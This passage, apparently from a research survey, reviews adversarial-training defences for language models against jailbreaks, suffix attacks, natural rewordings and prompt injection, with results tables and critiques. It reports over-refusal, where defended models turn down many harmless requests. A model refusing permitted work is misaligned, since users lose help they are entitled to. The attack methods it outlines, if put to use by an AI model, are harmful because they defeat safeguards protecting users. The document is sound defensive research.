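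Although hidden-state searches are far cheaper than searches over text, they still account for most of LAT's computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, put the share at about two thirds for an eight-step search. In July 2026 they proposed two savings. The first freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the hidden states,

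$$h \leftarrow h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

where $R$ and $W$ have only a few rows. The correction can change $h$ only within the few directions that make up the rows of $R$. The second saving runs the search on a copy of the model without its least important feed-forward units, and applies the perturbation it finds to the full model.

They tested this on language models fitted with a classification head, using labels, and not on chat models. On IMDB film reviews, gradient-searched suffixes succeeded at these rates, in percent:

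| Model | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Low-rank LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 58 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 97 | 19 | 19 | 14 | 33 |

Low-rank LAT trains at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model has, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 94% and 98%. It needed 29.6% less computation per update than full LAT on average, but only 16% less on the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest of the three. It also used 57% to 74% less memory, but it was clearly less robust than full LAT on every model.

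The table also compares perturbing embeddings (CAT) with perturbing hidden states (LAT), and LAT did better on all three models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which layer is perturbed, because LAT updated all the parameters and CAT updated fewer than 1% of them.

He and colleagues found that the correction worked much worse near the end of the model than in early or middle layers, perhaps because the perturbation had by then spread too far for a small correction to remove. Correcting only the last token also left the model vulnerable, since attention carries the perturbation from earlier tokens. Widening the correction on Pythia from one token to 20 lowered the success rate of suffixes from 61% to 26%. Removing a quarter of the units from the search copy then raised the rate to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%.

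### A search without a target answer

Targeted LAT keeps steering the model towards the same kind of harmful answer, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, addressed this in October 2026 with a search that uses no answer at all. It looks for 64 directions $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$ of length 1, each of which applies to every prompt and every token:

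1. Take eight harmful prompts, and add $\lambda v_k$ to the hidden state of every token after layer 10.
2. Measure how far this moves the hidden states after layer 20, and average the shift over the prompts. Call the average $c_k$.
3. Adjust the directions for ten steps to increase the nuclear norm of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_{64}]$, which is the sum of its singular values.

The nuclear norm is higher when the shifts are large and different from each other. For two shifts of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. Maximizing it doesn't guarantee variety, though. If the layers amplify one direction ten times as much as the next, the pair of directions that maximizes the norm is only about 11 degrees apart. In one run with 64 directions, an index of how many distinct shifts they produced fell from 55 to 22 after the first step and then recovered to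 around 40, so a good deal of variety survived.

With a single direction and a small $\lambda$, this search is a close relative of VAT's. Both then look for the dominant eigenvector of a matrix:

$$\text{target-free: } \bar{J}^\top \bar{J}, \qquad \text{VAT: } J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

Here $\bar{J}$ contains the average derivatives of the layer-20 states with respect to the added vector, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits for one input. Neither matrix involves a label. VAT measures only changes that affect the prediction and finds a separate direction for each input. The target-free search measures every change in the hidden states and uses the same directions across prompts. The actual $\lambda$ was 1.5 for Llama 3 and Mistral and 15 for Qwen, which may be too large for this approximation to be accurate.

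Training then uses two losses. On harmful prompts, it raises the probability of a refusal under each direction. On harmless prompts, it minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x, \theta_0) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, v_k, \theta)\,\big]$$

This is almost VAT's smoothness penalty, because it compares a clean prediction with a perturbed one. However, the clean prediction comes from the frozen original model instead of the current one, and the perturbation is one that strongly affects harmful prompts, not the worst case for $x$. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's normal answers. Only the method's search is "target-free"; the method as a whole still needs people or a classifier to sort prompts into harmful and harmless, and refusals to train on.

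Chen and colleagues compared it with targeted LAT on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average harmfulness score over seven types of attack and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused:

| Model | Harmfulness: original | Targeted LAT | Target-free | Refusals: original | Targeted LAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
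| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 38.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The target-free method was safer on average and refused fewer harmless requests. On Llama 3, about two thirds of its lead came from one type of attack, which disguises requests as code and which targeted LAT barely helped against. The target-free method lowered scores on reasoning and knowledge tests by 0.8 to 2.6 points from the original models, less than targeted LAT did. The refusal figures are harder to judge because Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts from the same benchmark, though not on the test prompts.

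In the run with 64 directions, random starting directions produced harmful answers 17% of the time. After two steps of the search, directions of the same length did so 72% of the time. The search therefore finds much more damaging perturbations, but Chen and colleagues did not compare training that uses it with training on stronger noise.

Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness to the variety of the training directions. They trained Qwen on 512 directions, on the 64 most dissimilar of these, and on a single targeted direction. The 64 worked as well as the 512, and both beat the single one. But they didn't try 64 similar directions, so the advantage over a single direction could come from the number of directions rather than their variety.

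By their count, finding one perturbation takes 0.31 passes, compared with 20 for a ten-step targeted search. They count a pass that processes 64 directions in parallel as one pass, although it does roughly 64 times the work and needs about 64 times the memory for activations. Their method was still much faster, taking 0.012 seconds per perturbation instead of 0.85.

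## Whether robustness to continuous perturbations protects against real text attacks

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow did not present their method as a defence because attackers supply text, not embeddings. The later work on chat models argues that a model that withstands attacks on its embeddings should also withstand text attacks, since every text attack reaches the model as a sequence of embeddings. An adversary who can change the embeddings freely can therefore do everything that someone typing a prompt can do, and more.

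### The containment argument and its gap

This works for an adversary with no limit on the perturbation, but training normally sets one. Suppose a request has embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_T$, and the model answers safely under every perturbation that moves each embedding by at most $\epsilon$. A second text with the same number of tokens and embeddings $e'_1, \dots, e'_T$ is then safe too, provided that

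$$\lVert e'_t - e_t \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t$$

The radii used in training are probably much too small to reach other tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues used 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of length $L$ with cosine similarity $c$ are $L\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, so they are within $0.1L$ of each other only if $c$ is at least 0.995. Even "good" and "bad", which were near neighbours in the recurrent network from 2016, were about $0.85L$ apart, or 8.5 to 17 times those radii. Unrelated words with perpendicular embeddings would be 14 to 28 times the radius apart. Chat models learn different embeddings, so these distances only indicate the scale. But unless a chat model's token embeddings are very close together, the ball around a typical token contains no other token, and the argument covers no text except the original request.

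A larger perturbation radius doesn't help against an attack that adds tokens. In a decoder, a suffix doesn't change the embeddings or hidden states of the request before it. The suffix acts through new positions, but training perturbs only the request, so the perturbations can't reproduce the suffix at any radius. Rewording a request usually changes its length too.

The argument also holds only if the model is safe everywhere in the ball, but training corrects only the points that a short gradient search finds. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) set the radius to $10^7$, effectively unlimited, and let the number of search steps limit the perturbation instead. A ball of that radius contains every text of the same length, but natural rewordings still drew harmful answers from the trained Llama 3 8B on 88% of the test requests.

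When continuous adversarial training stops a text attack, the model must therefore have generalised from the perturbations used in training to inputs well outside them.

### A theory based on in-context learning

In April 2026, Fu and Wang proposed an explanation of this generalisation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Their prompts contain $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved query $x_q$. The inputs $x_i$ are normally distributed vectors, and the labels are $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, with a new $w$ for every prompt. The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax. An embedding matrix $W$ first turns each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$.

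During training, an adversary moves the embedding of every example by at most $\epsilon$. At test time, a different adversary moves the last $M$ examples by at most $\rho$ each, before the embedding step. These altered examples represent a jailbreak suffix. The theory concerns whether training against the first adversary helps against the second.

Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. With one input variable of variance 1, an embedding that multiplies it by $\sigma$, and many examples, their solution reduces to

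$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \epsilon^2}\, w\, x_q$$

Without perturbations, the model predicts the correct answer, $w x_q$. With $\sigma = 1$, its prediction shrinks to half the correct value at $\epsilon = 1$ and a tenth of it at $\epsilon = 3$. The perturbations act much like L2 regularisation. They make the model rely less on its examples, so an attacker who alters some of them has less influence.

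For the general model, Fu and Wang prove this bound on the risk under attack, which is half the average squared error:

$$\text{risk} \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which $W$ stretches inputs along perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The bound rises with the strength of the attack and falls as the training radius $\epsilon$ grows.

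Fu and Wang say this clearly explains why continuous adversarial training works. Their bound does suggest how the training could help even when an attack moves an embedding far outside the ball, since the bound falls for any $\epsilon$ above zero. But a lower upper bound doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. In the proof, the $O(1)$ term is the average squared label, and a model that always predicts zero has a risk of half that value. The bound therefore never guarantees a lower risk than always predicting zero. The proof also drops the term that measures how well the predictions agree with the correct labels, so the bound doesn't reflect the harm from too large a radius. The nearest equivalent to always predicting zero in a chat model would be refusing everything, which is a real drawback of these methods.

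The setting is also far from that of a chat model. The attacker can shift an input by any small amount, which a token index doesn't allow. Fu and Wang point out that one-hot vectors pass through an embedding matrix just as their inputs do. However, one-hot vectors aren't normally distributed, and replacing a token always moves its vector by $\sqrt{2}$. The $O$ notation hides constants that depend on the input distribution, so the theorem doesn't give the radius a real model would need.

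### The embedding matrix

The bound suggests that an embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values. For singular values of 2 and 1, ignoring the constants, the fraction $\sum_i \sigma_i^4 / (\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4)$ is 17 without perturbations and 8.5 with $\epsilon = 1$. If the model's embeddings become ten times as large while $\epsilon$ stays at 1, the fraction returns to almost exactly 17. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow normalised the embeddings to prevent a model from offsetting the perturbations in this way.

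Fu and Wang instead add a penalty on the spread of the singular values, $\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is their mean. They compared ordinary continuous adversarial training (CAT) with this version on six chat models, using a radius of 0.05 and ten search steps. The table gives the average success rate of gradient-searched suffixes on 100 harmful requests. It also gives a win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of an older model. Each cell lists the original model, CAT, and CAT with the penalty, in percent:

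| Model | Success of suffixes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

CAT made suffix attacks less successful on all six models, although its perturbations never included a suffix. This is good evidence that robustness to continuous perturbations generalises to some extent to real text attacks.

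The case for the penalty is weaker. It greatly improved the win rate on Vicuna and Mistral, but lowered it on Llama 3.1. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it, and the lower weight alone could have preserved more of the models' conversational ability. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on either measure, which also makes it hard to attribute the gains to the penalty.

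In a separate test with radii from 0 to 0.1, CAT's win rate on Vicuna fell quickly as the radius grew. Enlarging the ball may therefore damage the model long before the ball contains other tokens.

### Reweighting the hardest examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the perturbations of existing methods and changed how training combines the losses. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the requests on which the perturbed model does worst. If $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on request $i$ of $n$, it replaces the average loss with

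$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda\eta + (\lambda + \kappa) \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$$

The constant $\eta$ limits how far the weights may move from uniform, measured by KL divergence, and $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. Each request's weight is proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. With losses of 1 and 3, the harder request gets 88% of the weight when $\lambda + \kappa = 1$ and 55% when it is 10.

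Zhang and colleagues tested four chat models on 40 harmful requests, using direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, automatically generated jailbreaks and gradient-searched suffixes. On Mistral 7B, the average attack success rate was 85.0% for the original model and 10.0% after CAT. WARDEN lowered the rate from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT and from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO.

Continuous training did less well on Llama models. For Llama 2 7B, suffixes succeeded 32.5% of the time both before and after Zhang and colleagues trained it with CAT. For Llama 3 8B, suffixes succeeded 10% of the time against the original model, 22.5% against their CAT model, and 2.5% against a released CAT model. The two CAT models differed by eight requests out of 40, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the training run or its settings.

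WARDEN can only reweight requests already in the training set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

### Suffixes stopped, rewordings missed

Dékány and colleagues introduced MixAT in 2025. It trains on text attacks as well as perturbed embeddings, so its training data include points outside the ball around the original request. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks had an average success rate of 1.25% against a released MixAT version of the chat model Zephyr 7B, and 5% against a released CAT version. CAT did better on Llama 3 8B, where the rates were 3.1% for MixAT and 1.25% for CAT.

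Hu and colleagues argue that both methods cover too few kinds of text. They say adversarial training can go wrong in two ways, by failing to find the worst perturbation around a training prompt and by using training prompts that don't represent what people might write. Continuous searches address only the first problem.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses another language model to generate varied, natural prompts for each harmful request. It keeps the 16 most effective and applies CAT to each. Hu and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. They counted an attack as successful on a request if any of its attempts worked, and some attacks made about 1,000 attempts. The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, were:

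| Test | Original | CAT | LAT | MixAT | Rewordings only | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-searched suffixes | 39 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Automated rewriting | 30 | 13 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Random surface changes | 99 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88 | 0 |
| Natural rewordings | 98 | 88 | 94 | 77 | 23 | 32 |
| Any attack | 100 | 88 | 94 | 77 | 88 | 36 |

The "rewordings only" model was trained on the generated prompts without embedding perturbations, so comparing it with DAT shows what the perturbations add. The perturbations reduced the attack success rate from 88% to 0% for random surface changes and from 20% to 8% for suffixes. They did not help against natural rewordings, where DAT did slightly worse than the "rewordings only" model.

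These results are the clearest evidence on transfer. Perturbing embeddings during training protects a model against text that disturbs a familiar request, even when the disturbance is far outside the range of perturbations used in training, but offers little protection against a fluent request that looks unlike the training prompts. LAT did no better than CAT here, so moving the perturbation into the hidden layers doesn't seem to solve the problem.

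DAT's result against rewordings calls for some caution, because the same kind of generator produced its training prompts and the test attack. In a separate experiment, adding variety to the training set by raising the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of natural rewordings from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality also mattered, since training on the 16 least effective prompts left the model more vulnerable than training on a single effective one.

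LAT did better in an independent comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a new defence that shifts a model's hidden states while it answers. The paper tested four chat models against thirteen jailbreak attacks, including fixed templates and rewritten requests. LAT made all four models safer, and on three of them it scored higher on safety than the new defence. On Llama 3.1 8B the two were about equally safe, but LAT did markedly more damage to general ability. LAT had about twice as much training data, so the comparison isn't entirely even. The safety score is also an average over prompts, so a few successful rewordings barely change it, whereas Hu and colleagues count a request as broken if one attempt in a thousand works.

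### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions come from a document, email or web page that the model reads for the user, rather than from the user, as in a jailbreak. In *SecPO* (October 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues tested whether continuous perturbations help against prompt injection. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore injected instructions, starting from Meta-SecAlign, an existing recipe that uses fixed text attacks.

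For the continuous version, they added ten free embedding vectors to each training example and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. These vectors occupy new positions, so this design avoids the problem that ordinary perturbations can't represent added tokens. They tried three placements, making six configurations in all. The success rates of fixed injections on 9,160 test examples were:

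| Training | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors at random points in the injection | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Vectors between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Vectors at the end of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The undefended model followed 98.1% of the injections, and training on fixed text attacks alone reduced this to 1.8%. None of the six configurations improved on that, and they also lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks. With ten steps and vectors between sentences, the model scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 69.7% on school mathematics problems, compared with 46.7% and 84.4% after training on fixed attacks.

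However, Chen and colleagues tested these six models only on fixed injections, which are close to what the baseline trained on. Their main experiment shows how little this test reveals. It includes three adaptive attacks, which search for injections that work on the particular model:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed injections | Evolutionary search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
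| None | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Fixed text attacks | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Searched text attacks | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched text attacks, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Training on fixed attacks looks slightly better than training on searched attacks in the first column, but about three to four times worse in the others. A continuous configuration that scored 2.2% on fixed injections might therefore be more or less robust than the 1.8% baseline against an adaptive attacker. The results show only that continuous training had drawbacks and brought no gain on fixed injections.

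The searched attacks consist of real text, with 240 attempts per training example against the current model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Researchers usually perturb embeddings because they consider searching over text impractical. The search still takes a lot of computation, but it is now practical for a model of this size.

The SecPO loss is surprisingly close to VAT. Let $x'$ be an input with an injection and $x$ the same input without it. A secure model should respond to $x'$ as the original model responds to $x$, so Chen and colleagues minimise

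$$-\log s\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x', \theta)}{p(y^+ \mid x, \theta_0)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x', \theta)}{p(y^- \mid x, \theta_0)}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the logistic function and $\theta_0$ is the frozen original model. The preferred answer $y^+$ is the original model's response to the clean input, and $y^-$ is its response to the injected instruction. The standard loss has $x'$ in place of $x$ in the denominators, which keeps the new model close to the original's insecure behaviour. Against the same searched attacks, the new loss cut success rates by a further factor of two to three, and average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

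The clean response works as a virtual label, although it comes from a frozen model and the perturbation is real text. Virtual labels suit prompt injection better than jailbreaks because an injection shouldn't change the answer to the user's question, so the clean response is the right target even when nobody has labelled it.

### How LAT changes refusal inside the model

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared the hidden states, rather than the answers, of three Llama 2 7B chat models: the ordinary model, one trained on perturbed embeddings, and one trained on perturbed hidden states (latent adversarial training, or LAT). In all three, the hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests, but LAT concentrated more of this difference in a few directions.

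The LAT model held up somewhat better against interference based on the other models, but worse against interference based on its own hidden states. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal out and make it harder to disable. A more compact representation of refusal may be more consistent and also easier to target. This matters mostly for models with public weights, because the interference requires access to the hidden states. The study provides little evidence about typed attacks and covers only one model.

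### Over-refusal

A model can resist attacks by refusing too much, and some of the gains above came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, adding one version of WARDEN to CAT reduced average attack success from 6.25% to 0%, but the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. On Zephyr 7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO reduced attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Other combinations avoided this problem. For example, adding WARDEN to MixAT on Llama 3 lowered attack success from 3.1% to 1.25% and raised the share answered from 90% to 100%.

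Testing with simple requests can also miss over-refusal. The CAT version of Llama 3 trained by Zhang and colleagues answered all 40 of their simple requests. Hu and colleagues used XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious. Their CAT model scored 46.4%, against 66.0% for the original, so it refused more often, though its MMLU score was almost unchanged (63.7% against 63.8%). DAT had the same XSTest score as CAT, so on Llama 3 its added robustness came without further refusals.

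### The number and kind of attempts

How a study counts attempts can change its results as much as the choice of defence. In Fu and Wang's tests, 12.6% of individual attempts with suffixes succeeded against the CAT version of Vicuna. They ran each attack prompt five times, and 31% of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer. An attacker can usually try again, so the 31% figure is closer to the actual risk.

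Small test sets add uncertainty. MixAT with WARDEN had no failures on Zephyr 7B under any of the four kinds of attack, but with only 40 requests per attack, the true attack success rate could still be about 7%.

For MixAT on Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 3.1%, while Hu and colleagues found that at least one attack succeeded on 77% of requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, and possibly different versions of MixAT. But most of the gap probably comes from the natural rewordings, which Zhang and colleagues did not include. Of the other attacks that Hu and colleagues tested on MixAT, the most successful had a success rate of 4%.
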